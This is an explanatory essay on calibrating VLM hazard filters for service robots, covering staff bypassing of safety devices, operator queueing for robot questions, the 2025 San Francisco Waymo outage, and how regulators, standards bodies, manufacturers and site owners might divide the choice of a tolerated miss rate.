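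ISO 14119, the standard for interlocks, which stop a machine when someone opens a guard, treats disabling as something designers should foresee. The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), includes bypasses made with coins, string or adhesive tape, and has a chapter on reducing the motivation to defeat a device. Fortress Safety's *ISO 14119 (2013)* explains the procedure in the previous edition:

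1. Apply the basic protective measures.
2. Check whether anyone would still have a reason to defeat the device.
3. If so, try to remove the reason by changing the design or adding another operating mode, such as one for finding faults.
4. Make the device harder to defeat only if a reason remains.

For the second step, designers fill in a table that records, for each task and operating mode, whether the task is possible without defeating the device and what a worker would gain by defeating it. Pilz's *Stop manipulation* (2020) lists speed, visibility and avoiding interruptions among the possible gains. IFA's *A new app* (2018) treats even the smallest gain as a sign of an incentive. If a worker can't do a necessary task without defeating the device, the machine is unsafe, however small the other gains are.

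The standard covers interlocks on guards, not VLMs, but a robot's designer could use the same table. Staff might bypass the VLM by covering the camera, pressing an override or pushing the robot through a doorway by hand. If the VLM keeps treating a polished floor as wet, the designer should reduce the incentive to bypass it before locking the override. A slow mode that lets the robot cross such floors under supervision would help, and a better VLM would help more.

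Even occasional bypassing can cancel the benefit of a stricter threshold. If staff turn the filter off for a share b of the time, and hazards are spread evenly over the day, then:

miss rate in use = miss rate with the filter on × (1 − b) + b

Constraining bands 1–4 instead of bands 1–3 cuts the miss rate from 6% to 2% but adds 200 spurious constraints a day. If staff respond by turning the filter off more than 4.1% of the time, about an hour a day, the stricter robot misses more hazards than the lenient one. Constraining band 5 as well removes the remaining 2%, but 29 minutes a day without the filter would bring the miss rate back to 2%.

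### How many questions an operator can answer

Suppose a remote team answers questions from 40 robots. Each robot asks six questions an hour, and each answer takes 30 seconds on average, so every hour brings 240 questions and two hours of work.

Two operators can keep up only if each new question arrives exactly when one of them becomes free. Real questions arrive irregularly, so operators sometimes sit idle, and when several questions arrive together, a queue forms that they have no spare capacity to clear. If arrivals are random and answer times vary widely, an average of about 16 questions will be waiting after one hour and nearly 50 after eight, when a new question waits about 12 minutes. If each operator takes ten minutes of breaks an hour, the two can answer only 200 questions an hour, and the queue grows by another 40 every hour.

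The table uses a standard queueing formula with the same assumptions.

| Operators | Share of time spent answering | Questions that have to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | Eventually nearly all | Keeps growing |
| 3 | 67% | 44% | 13 seconds |
| 4 | 50% | 17% | 3 seconds |

This assumes that a robot puts the uncertain job aside and moves on to other jobs, so it keeps asking questions at the same rate. If it stops and waits for an answer instead, it asks no more questions while it waits, so the queue levels off. With two operators, about five of the 40 robots would then be idle at any moment.

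Questions are harder to handle when they arrive together. If the lights fail and all 40 robots ask at once, answering them takes 20 minutes of work, which three operators can finish in about seven minutes. The average robot waits just over three minutes for an operator to start on its question, instead of 13 seconds, and the last one waits six and a half minutes. Adding staff to handle the average load does little to shorten these waits, because the questions share a cause and so arrive together.

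*Reverse to Advance* (2026) gives a formula for the average load and makes the same warning about simultaneous alerts:

operator's load = number of robots × intervention time / running time

One robot learning to handle test tubes needed 42 seconds of intervention in 1,365 seconds of running. At that rate, ten robots would take up 31% of one operator's time, and 40 would take up 123%. On the easiest of the four tasks tested, 40 robots would take up only 34%. These figures are projected from a single robot, so they leave out any problems caused by one person switching between many.

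The 30-second figure may also be too low. In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026), some participants wrote requests for help and others acted on them. Those who acted on them took a median of 11.3 minutes, including instructions and rating forms, for a session with six requests, or just under two minutes per request. If an answer takes even one minute, the fleet of 40 creates four hours of operator work every hour and needs at least five operators.

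Operators usually have other work besides responding to alerts. Participants in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) supervised a Spot robot exploring outdoors. They watched its progress on a map, decided whether each alert required them to intervene, and set a waypoint if it did. At the same time, they checked photographs of objects the robot had detected. An operator in this position has to stop one task and understand another before responding, and the earlier alarm experiment suggests that people do worse at both tasks if many alerts are needless.

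Designers disagree about whether one person should handle several requests at a time. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) assigns each remote operator one vehicle at a time and leaves fleet monitoring to someone else. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) tested alert, rested operators guiding automated vehicles past road works and found that they could handle several requests in parallel, within limits. According to the paper, the practical limit depends on how long a vehicle can go without attention and how many missed requests are acceptable.

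The alarm experiments measured how false alerts affect speed and accuracy in sessions of under an hour, so they can't show how well someone would answer a robot's two-hundredth question about hazards on a night shift, or whether trust would recover after the robot improved.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected as many as 130,000 customers and turned off traffic lights at major junctions. Videos showed driverless Waymo taxis stopped in the middle of the street with hazard lights flashing (Bloomberg Government, *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage*, 2025).

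Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo writes in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day during a power outage. The outage also caused a spike in confirmation requests, which led to a backlog. Some responses came late, and the delays added to the congestion.

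The cars had a working rule for broken traffic lights, and asking an operator was an extra precaution. On an ordinary day, asking would have delayed a car by a few seconds at an occasional broken light. If one in 20 of the 7,000 crossings had led to a request (the one-in-20 rate is invented), operators would have received 350 extra requests from a single cause, many of them close together.

According to an analysis by Stanford CIS, the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford's law school, some robotaxis also blocked others, so operators might have needed to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the remote assistance system handles each car separately. The power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), which could leave cars unable to reach an operator. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer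 at Carnegie Mellon University, told Insurance Journal, in *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), that regulators should require proof that such vehicles can handle an earthquake.

An indoor robot usually has easier options than a car. It moves slowly, it can often wait beside a wall, and staff can walk over, check the floor and push a small robot aside. A car stopped at a junction blocks other traffic, perhaps including ambulances, and moving it may require a driver. Waiting for an answer therefore causes much less trouble in most corridors than on most roads, except in places such as doorways, where stopping is itself a hazard.

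A power cut could easily cause a similar backlog indoors, though. In a hospital, it might darken the corridors, stop the lifts and disconnect the wireless network, leaving every robot with a question it could not send. An operator can prepare by giving robots a default action that needs no answer, such as moving to a marked waiting area, and by letting one answer apply to every robot with the same problem.

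### Adding these reactions to the costs

An engineer can include the reactions in the prices of the two errors. For a spurious constraint, the addition is the number of misses it causes by making staff dismiss warnings or turn off the filter:

full cost of a spurious constraint = direct cost + (misses it causes × cost of a miss)

Suppose the 200 spurious constraints from band 4 lead staff to turn the filter off for 2% of the day. The filter would catch 49 of the day's 50 hazards if it stayed on, so this causes 0.98 extra misses a day, or 0.0049 per spurious constraint.

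| Case | Cost of a miss | Direct cost of a spurious constraint | Full cost | Original R | New R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water over a laptop | $10.15 | $0.145 | $0.195 | 70 | 52 |
| Coffee over a child | $1,356.10 | $0.145 | $6.79 | 9,350 | 200 |

With the laptop, the robot constrains bands 1 to 3 at both ratios. With the coffee, it constrained everything at a ratio of 9,350, but at 200 it should leave band 5 open, because the 600 extra stops would cause more misses than they prevent.

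However expensive the injury, the new ratio can't exceed 1/0.0049, or about 204. Even someone who refuses to weigh injuries against lost time therefore has a reason to limit spurious constraints. But the engineer shouldn't apply the figure of 0.0049 everywhere, because staff may tolerate 50 needless stops a day and give up at 300. The engineer needs to know how staff react near the threshold being considered. One way to find out is to run two thresholds for several weeks each and record overrides, covered cameras and time with the filter off.

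The cost of a question also depends on how many other questions there are. At the rates used earlier, $30 an hour for the operator and half a cent a second for the robot, a 30-second answer costs 25 cents of the operator's time and 15 cents of the robot's, or 40 cents in total. With three operators, an extra question waits 13 seconds on average and delays the questions behind it. Together, these delays add about 70 seconds of waiting across the fleet, worth another 35 cents, which brings the full cost to about 75 cents.

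If a spurious constraint costs 60 cents and a miss costs far more, the three-way rule sometimes favours asking a question that costs 40 cents, but never one that costs 75. A robot with access to the length of the operators' queue could update the cost of a question itself, asking freely when operators are idle and taking the detour when they are busy.

Wrong answers may do more harm than delay. In the earlier calculation, a helper overlooks 5% of hazards and the robot asks 307 questions a day about bands 3 and 4. Only seven of those questions concern real hazards, so someone who always answered "no hazard" would be right 98% of the time. At R = 50, the total cost was about 179, compared with 300 for a robot that never asks. If boredom or haste raised the share of overlooked hazards above about 40%, asking would be worse than never asking.

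An operator can measure what share of hazards people catch by mixing images of known hazards into the questions. The check has to run late in a shift and at busy times as well as at the start. Test images must be about as rare as real hazards, because people would pay more attention than they normally do if half the questions showed an obvious spill.

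## Who should set the tolerated miss rate

A hospital can measure how many hazards its robots and staff miss, but it needs a limit to compare the result with. Most of the research described so far leaves that limit to the user. In KnowNo, the user picks a success target. In RCIP, the user also limits the number of questions, and in the COVID-19 method, the user picks a separate limit for each group of patients. The mathematics works for any value, so the researchers did not need to decide who the user is. For a robot that carries coffee and medicine, the user could be any of several people or organisations.

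| Possible user | What they control |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer | The VLM, the safety filter and the settings the robot arrives with |
| Integrator | How the robot fits a particular building, including its routes, speed and extra sensors |
| Employer or site owner | Whether to buy the robot, what it carries and who works near it |
| Household | Which rooms it enters and which jobs it does |
| Operator | Its daily running, including overrides and answers to its questions |

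The person who gets hurt may not have bought, installed or operated the robot. The wheelchair user who found a Starship robot on the curb cut had done none of these. Rachman and colleagues imagine a care home in 2036, where a government has sent humanoid robots to make beds and carry pots of coffee. The government would choose the robots and the managers would run them, but the residents would get scalded.

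### The candidates

Manufacturers know most about the robot. They can see the VLM's scores, change the model and collect examples from a whole fleet, whereas few hospitals could gather the thousands of hazards needed to test whether the robot meets a strict limit on misses. Manufacturers may also have to pay when the robot injures someone. The EU's revised product liability directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

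Manufacturers' customers notice spurious constraints every day and misses only rarely, so sales pressure favours a looser threshold. Liability corrects this only if an injured person can show what went wrong, and a VLM that overlooks a wet floor leaves no alarm in the log. Liability can also give manufacturers a reason to make their robots stop too often, if they must pay for scalds but not for blood samples delivered late.

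A standards committee could give every manufacturer the same limit and the same definition of a hazard. Hospitals could then compare robots, and small firms would not have to invent their own tests. But committees work slowly. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that key safety standards lag behind the technology. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) summarises a trade-magazine guide to five ISO documents on humanoid and legged robots, none of which ISO had published when the guide was written. A committee's expertise also covers only part of the question, because engineers can calculate how many hazards a test needs but not how many scalds patients should accept.

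Regulators have authority over risks to people who never agreed to bear them. A visitor can't negotiate with the manufacturer of every robot in a corridor, but a public body can set one limit for all the robots, inspect them and answer to elected politicians. The usual objection is that regulators become too cautious because they get blamed for accidents but seldom for useful work that never happens. A 2026 UK government policy paper makes this complaint about nuclear safety. It criticises guidance that sets a public radiation target of 0.02 millisieverts, when the average person in Britain receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources. The government is not a neutral judge, because it also wants to build reactors faster.

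Site owners know things that neither a regulator nor a manufacturer can see, such as when children visit, which corridors flood and how quickly a nurse can answer a question. In the earlier example, adding a patient's medicine to a tray of coffee cut the cost ratio R from about 9,350 to 40, and only the hospital knows what is on the tray. But site owners gain from faster deliveries, while other people suffer most of the harm from an injury. Few hospitals also employ anyone who could check a manufacturer's calibration.

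Users and bystanders have the most direct claim to set the rate, because they get hurt. Someone who lets a robot carry water over their own laptop in return for quicker service wrongs nobody. But consent works badly once other people are involved. A toddler or a resident with dementia can't give it, and a householder can't give it on behalf of a guest. If every passer-by had a veto, one refusal would stop the robot for everyone. Residents' councils and workplace safety representatives can speak for the people who use a building regularly, but not for someone who visits once.

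No candidate has all three of technical knowledge, local knowledge and authority over risks to other people, which is a reason to divide the decision. Existing rules already divide it to some extent, though they were not written with VLMs in mind.

### What the machinery standards settle

ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety, sets an order of work but not a tolerated miss rate. Designers first identify the hazards and estimate the risks. They then change the design to reduce those risks, add guards or protective devices against the risks that are left, and warn users about any that still remain. They repeat the process until they judge the risk low enough. For the coffee robot, designers would put a lid on the cup first, then improve the VLM, and only then add a warning sign.

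ISO 13849-1 does contain numbers, in the form of a range of dangerous failures per hour for each of its performance levels.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours | Average running time per failure |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 to 10 | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 1 to 3 | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 0.1 to 1 | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | Under 0.1 | Over 1,140 years |

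Authority is already divided between the committee, which decided how much reliability each combination of severity, exposure and avoidability requires, and the designer, who rates the machine on all three. A designer who rates a scald as slight instead of serious gets a less demanding reliability requirement, even though the calculation is correct.

ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, with part 1 for manufacturers and part 2 for the integrators who build the robots into working installations. The 2011 edition generally required performance level *d* unless a risk assessment justified a different one. The 2025 edition gives separate requirements for individual safety functions, such as stopping or limiting speed. It excludes consumer products and service robots in places open to the public, so it does not cover a kitchen robot or a delivery robot among hospital visitors. None of these three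 standards sets a tolerated miss rate for a VLM.

### Why failures per hour are not misses per hazard

Applying level *d* to the VLM would be an impractical way to fill that gap. If the robot in the five-band example runs around the clock with a miss rate of 2%, it misses one hazard a day, which is about 42,000 times the highest rate that level *d* permits. To meet level *d*, it could miss only one hazard in about 2.1 million. Showing this with 95% confidence would require a test with about 6.2 million hazards and no misses, and the robot would take 342 years to encounter that many hazards in its normal work.

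The comparison is misleading, however, because the two rates count different events. A dangerous hardware failure, such as a stuck relay, can disable the safety filter until somebody notices. If nobody notices for a day, the robot meets 50 hazards without protection. A miss leaves it unprotected against one hazard, and the filter may catch the next one.

Engineers can estimate a relay's failure rate from how long similar parts have lasted, but a VLM's misses per hour depend on how many hazards the building contains:

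misses per hour = hazards per hour × miss rate

Moving the robot to a ward with twice as many spills would double its hourly misses, even with no change to the robot, but would not affect a relay's failure rate.

Hardware engineers often improve reliability by adding a second channel, since two relays rarely stick at the same time, but two copies of the same VLM would fail on the same images. Electronics can also run self-tests, such as checking that a circuit still responds, whereas a VLM produces no fault signal when it misses a hazard. ISO 13849-1 covers ordinary software mainly through rules for development and testing, because software does not wear out.

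A supplier can therefore truthfully advertise a level *d* safety controller even if its VLM misses 15% of hazards. The rating covers only how reliably the controller applies the constraints it receives, so a buyer needs a separate figure for how often the VLM fails to supply one.

### European law from January 2027

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will replace the current directive on 20 January 2027. It sets no tolerated miss rate and leaves most of the decision to the manufacturer, who must assess the risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and decide whether they need reducing. Its order of risk-reduction measures resembles that of ISO 12100. The stated aim is to eliminate any risk, but where the state of the art does not allow this, the manufacturer must get as close as possible and tell users about the remaining risks.

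The manufacturer must also set the limits of each safety function. Operators may not change settings in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, and neither may the machine while it is learning. A hospital therefore could not loosen a VLM's threshold beyond the manufacturer's limit. The rule also restricts the adaptive method described earlier, which narrows its safety margin after a run of accurate predictions. The manufacturer would have to establish in advance how narrow the margin can safely get.

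The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* requires an outside body to assess every product in its six highest-risk categories, which include safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. The regulation does not define "self-evolving". A VLM that keeps learning on site clearly fits the description, but one whose weights stay fixed after training may not. If it doesn't, the manufacturer might avoid the outside assessment, even though a fixed VLM can miss just as many hazards.

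Some household robots may fall outside the regulation because it excludes domestic appliances covered by the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. People using robots at home, who have the least technical help and may live with toddlers, therefore have less certainty about which rules protect them.

The EU's AI Act would have added a second set of requirements for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. In July 2026 the European Union changed this plan in a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The main dates are now:

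- 20 January 2027: the Machinery Regulation applies.
- 2 December 2027: the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to listed uses, such as certain biometric systems.
- 2 August 2028: they apply to AI in other regulated products, and equivalent requirements for machinery must apply by the same date.

For machinery, the European Commission has to write those requirements into the Machinery Regulation instead of applying them through the AI Act. They will cover areas such as data quality, human oversight, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) gives a vision system that detects people as an example of the affected technology. It notes that no harmonised standards for AI in machinery exist yet, so for now manufacturers have to interpret the general requirements themselves.

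The Commission could use the new requirements to set a limit on misses, or at least to require manufacturers to publish one. An individual country has less power to do this, because the Machinery Regulation prevents member states from blocking a compliant machine on safety grounds it covers, although they may make rules to protect people while a machine is in use. A country could therefore probably require hospitals to keep robots away from children's wards, but it probably could not ban the sale of a compliant robot for missing more hazards than the country would like.

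### Britain's limits on the risk of death

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* shows how a regulator can set a public limit without choosing a setting for every machine. It sorts risks into three regions, using the chance that a particular person will die in a year:

| Boundary | Workers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable above | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable below | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

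A risk between the two boundaries is tolerable if the organisation responsible has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable. The public limit applies to people who have a risk imposed on them in the wider interest of society. It is ten times stricter than the limit for workers.

HSE chose this structure because it found fault with each simpler rule. A fixed limit protects everyone equally, but can lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases. Weighing costs against benefits avoids that problem, but sets no upper limit on the risk to one person. Requiring the best available technology ignores cost, and HSE notes that furniture makers would have to keep their factories as clean as a drug manufacturer's. HSE's framework combines all three rules, much as an operator can combine a ceiling on misses with a cost ratio and a better VLM.

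The limits can be converted into a miss rate. At an α of 2%, the robot in the five-band example misses 365 hazards a year. If one miss in 1,000 injures someone and one injury in 1,000 is fatal, the robot causes 0.000365 deaths a year, or one in about 2,740 years. Both fractions are invented. If 100 people share that risk equally, each has a one in 274,000 chance a year of being killed by the robot, which is in the tolerable region.

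If one care-home resident sits beside the robot's route all day and bears half the risk, a 2% miss rate gives that resident about a one in 5,500 chance of dying each year, above the public limit of one in 10,000. To meet that limit, the robot could miss no more than about 1.1% of hazards. A care worker in the same place would be well within the limit for workers at 2%. So the acceptable miss rate depends on who is nearby, as well as on how many people the robot hurts in total. In *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, its guidance for major industrial sites, HSE tells inspectors to consider a hypothetical person at greatest risk.

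These limits are too loose to use as targets. In 1999–2000 a construction worker's chance of dying at work was about one in 21,000 a year, and a service worker's was about one in 389,000. A robot that exposed a care worker to a yearly risk of one in 1,000 would be nearly 390 times as dangerous as an average service job. HSE writes that the limits "rarely bite" and describes them as guidelines to apply with common sense. The limits also cover only deaths, so they do not directly limit scalds.

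Averages can also hide people who deserve more protection. In Britain in the late 1990s, gas killed about one person in 1.5 million a year, a risk many would regard as negligible. HSE still took action against landlords who skipped safety checks, because their tenants, often young people, faced a much higher risk.

### Gross disproportion as a multiplier

For risks in the tolerable region, British law requires an employer to adopt a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. This is stricter than simply comparing costs with benefits. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* traces the test to *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case. In HSE's deliberately extreme examples, spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill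 150 people would not.

HSE has no formula for when costs become grossly disproportionate to benefits. In its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, HSE reports rules of thumb from its nuclear safety inspectors. For risks to workers, costs can be up to three times the benefits before the disproportion counts as gross. For risks to the public, the factor is two when the risk is low and ten when it is high.

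For a robot, the factor multiplies the cost ratio. In the five-band example, constraining band 4 adds 100 spurious constraints for each miss it avoids. If a miss that can injure someone counts as much as 50 spurious constraints, the cost is twice the benefit, and an ordinary comparison would leave band 4 open. With a factor of two the case is borderline, and with a factor of three or ten the operator has to constrain the band. Constraining band 5 adds 600 spurious constraints per miss avoided, which is 12 times the benefit, so even a factor of ten does not require it.

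The disproportion factor gives safety extra weight against lost work, but it should not give one person's injury more weight than another's. Under the HSE guidance on major industrial sites, inspectors should subtract any risk that a measure transfers to other people. For the tray that holds both coffee and medicine, a miss costs about $1,356, and each spurious constraint adds $33.37 of expected injury to patients waiting for a dose. Constraining band 4 would avoid one miss but add about $3,337 of injury through delays. No disproportion factor can justify the constraint, because it would cause more harm than it prevents.

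Critics argue that the multiplier has no proper basis in the statute. Nail (2025), a lawyer writing for Burges Salmon, cites a 2011 remark in the UK's highest court that the test was an "unjustified gloss" on the law. In November 2025, a government taskforce on nuclear regulation proposed that ministers rather than individual regulators should define the national standard for tolerable risk, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The government has since promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for nuclear employers, and aimed to complete any changes by the end of 2026, but it is not revising the tolerability framework itself.

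One clear advantage of the multiplier for robots is that it makes an extra allowance for injury visible, so an operator does not have to hide it in an inflated estimate of what a scald costs. But choosing a multiplier of two, three or ten is a judgment about fairness that more data on scalds will not settle.

### Can engineers leave the value judgment to others?

Philosophers of science have argued about a similar question since the 1950s. They use the term "inductive risk" for the chance of accepting a claim that is false or rejecting one that is true. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, reasoned as follows:

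1. Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely.
2. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
4. Deciding how bad a mistake would be is a value judgment, so accepting hypotheses involves value judgments.

Rudner argued that people should demand much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The threshold formula 1 / (1 + R) expresses the same idea in numbers, and testing the VLM cannot determine R.

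Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is, instead of accepting or rejecting it, and leave the decision to the people who have to act. One of his examples was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor vaccinating a child and a vet vaccinating a monkey need different levels of certainty that the batch is safe, so both can use the same probability, but not the same verdict of "safe".

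Jeffrey's advice suits robots well because a manufacturer can supply a calibrated probability and let other people choose the cost ratio, which is also how Elkan recommends handling costs. But the robot has to go ahead, stop or ask, so somebody must still make the value judgment that turns the probability into an action.

The people who produce the probability also have to make some judgments. Rudner argued that even a scientist who only reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct. Jeffrey disagreed, arguing that believing something to a certain degree is different from accepting a statement about that degree. Even if Jeffrey is right about beliefs, a published miss rate is a statement, and whoever publishes it has to decide how sure to be first. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% takes tests on at least 299 hazards for 95% confidence and at least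 459 for 99% confidence, so a manufacturer weighs the cost of testing against the harm of being wrong.

Heather Douglas took the argument further in a 2000 paper on inductive risk, which examined studies of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists who looked at the same slides of rat liver at different times disagreed about which contained tumours. Counting borderline slides as tumours risks overstating the danger, and leaving them out risks understating it. Values can therefore affect the data before anyone calculates a probability. In a later chapter, *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas argues more generally that philosophers could not fully exclude values even from the weighing of evidence.

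Robot calibration also has borderline cases. Suppose a test contains 470 obvious hazards, of which the VLM misses five, and 30 slightly damp patches of floor, of which it misses 20. If the labellers treat the damp patches as harmless, the miss rate is 5/470, or 1.1%, and the robot passes a 2% limit under the counting rule given earlier. If they treat them as hazards, the miss rate is 25/500, or 5%, and the robot fails. The VLM and its threshold are the same in both cases, so the people who write the labelling instructions can have as much influence over safety as those who set α.

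In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees that critics were right to find fault with Rudner's argument, but concludes that scientists who advise policymakers still have to make value judgments, partly because of the form in which they must communicate their results. A robot with three settings called "careful", "normal" and "fast" raises the same problem. Its designer has already chosen which thresholds the hospital can have, and the word "normal" encourages the hospital to pick that setting.

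Jeffrey was right that the people who build a VLM should not decide how much an injury counts for everyone who uses it. Douglas's argument shows why giving others a probability isn't enough, since they also need to know how the builders labelled the difficult cases. A public body or a hospital can choose R, but specialists still have to make the judgments within the test, so other people need to be able to inspect those judgments.

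### A public ceiling with local freedom to be stricter

One workable division gives each party the part of the decision it is best placed to make:

1. A regulator sets the highest risk that a robot may impose on the most exposed person, with separate limits for death and for lesser injuries.
2. A standards committee defines the hazards, the treatment of borderline cases, the test method and the required confidence.
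3. The manufacturer works out what miss rate those limits imply for a described use, shows that the robot meets it, and prevents anyone from choosing a looser threshold.
4. The site owner chooses any permitted threshold at least as strict, and decides where the robot goes and what it carries.
5. Staff, residents and visitors report misses and needless stops, and their representatives take part when the site owner reviews the setting.

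Suppose these steps lead to a 10% ceiling on the miss rate in the five-band example. The loosest permitted setting then constrains bands 1 to 3, with a miss rate of 6%. A hospital with many frail patients could also constrain band 4 to reduce the rate to 2%, while a quiet office could stay at 6%. Neither could constrain only bands 1 and 2, however much time that would save, because the miss rate would exceed the ceiling.

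According to HSE, a British employer can adopt a higher standard than the accepted one without obliging others to follow, and can later return to the accepted standard. HSE settles what counts as good practice by discussing it with groups such as employers, trade unions and suppliers. A regulator doing the same for hospital robots would need to include patients and visitors, who belong to none of those groups.

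The arrangement's main weakness is that it assumes a stricter threshold is safer. Staff may switch off a filter that stops the robot too often, and a stricter threshold might also make the robot stop in more doorways or deliver more medicine late. The manufacturer should therefore test the strictest available setting as well as the loosest, and the ceiling should apply to misses in actual use, including those that occur while staff have bypassed the filter.

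A regulator could instead approve a threshold for each site. That would account better for local conditions, and it may be worth the effort for a large hospital with 20 robots. But it would be far too slow for thousands of homes, and it would give site owners a reason to delay improvements that required a new approval.

Households need a different split, because one person may own everything at risk in a room. The owner could choose any miss rate for damage to their own laptop. The public ceiling should still apply to hazards that can injure people, since children and guests did not choose the robot. The VLM must be able to tell the two kinds of hazard apart, and when it can't, the robot should use the public ceiling.

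Any ceiling will also need revising as VLMs improve and accidents reveal new hazards. The Machinery Regulation requires member states to send the Commission data every five years on accidents and serious near misses involving the categories of machine it lists, but manufacturers may replace a VLM several times in that period. The monitoring and incident reporting that the Commission must add to the regulation by August 2028 could provide evidence sooner, if it covers misses that hurt nobody.

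### What each party needs to know

Dividing the decision works only if each party can check what the others have done. European Union law already requires some of the information needed for these checks. Manufacturers have to tell users about residual risks and, where applicable, let them test the safety functions. Control systems must make it possible to keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. For machines with self-evolving behaviour, data on safety-related decisions must be kept for a year. Authorities can ask for these records to check compliance, but those provisions don't give an equivalent right to a patient who has been scalded.

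The authority cannot tell from a log of decisions what the VLM overlooked, so it also needs the camera images from a random sample of judgments, or labels made by people who saw those images.

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare the systems' accuracy in the instructions. If the Commission copies that requirement into machinery law, it should also require the miss rate and spurious rate, because a robot that misses every hazard can still have high accuracy if hazards are rare.

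Different readers need different amounts of detail:

| Reader | Information |
|---|---|
| Regulator | The labelling instructions, calibration results, chosen confidence level, software versions and reports of misses |
| Site owner | Both error rates for each kind of hazard at every available threshold, the cost ratio each threshold implies, and the conditions of the test |
| Staff | The threshold in use, who chose it, the hazards the robot tends to miss, and how to report one |
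| Visitor | What the robot may fail to notice, how to stop it, and whom to tell |

The visitor's version could fit on a sign at the entrance, which might warn that the robot sometimes overlooks spills and small children and show where the stop button is. A sign gives people a chance to protect themselves, but it does not amount to consent, since a patient can't choose another corridor in an emergency.

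Manufacturers have reasons to resist publishing a tolerated miss rate. A lawyer could present "we accept 2% misses" to a court as proof that the company expected injuries, and a competitor that published nothing might look safer. Voluntary disclosure puts the most candid firms at a disadvantage, which a rule covering every manufacturer would remove. Firms can reasonably keep some details secret, such as their source code, and the regulation already requires authorities to protect trade secrets. But firms should have to publish the miss rate, because the people it puts at risk did not choose it and have no other way to learn it.
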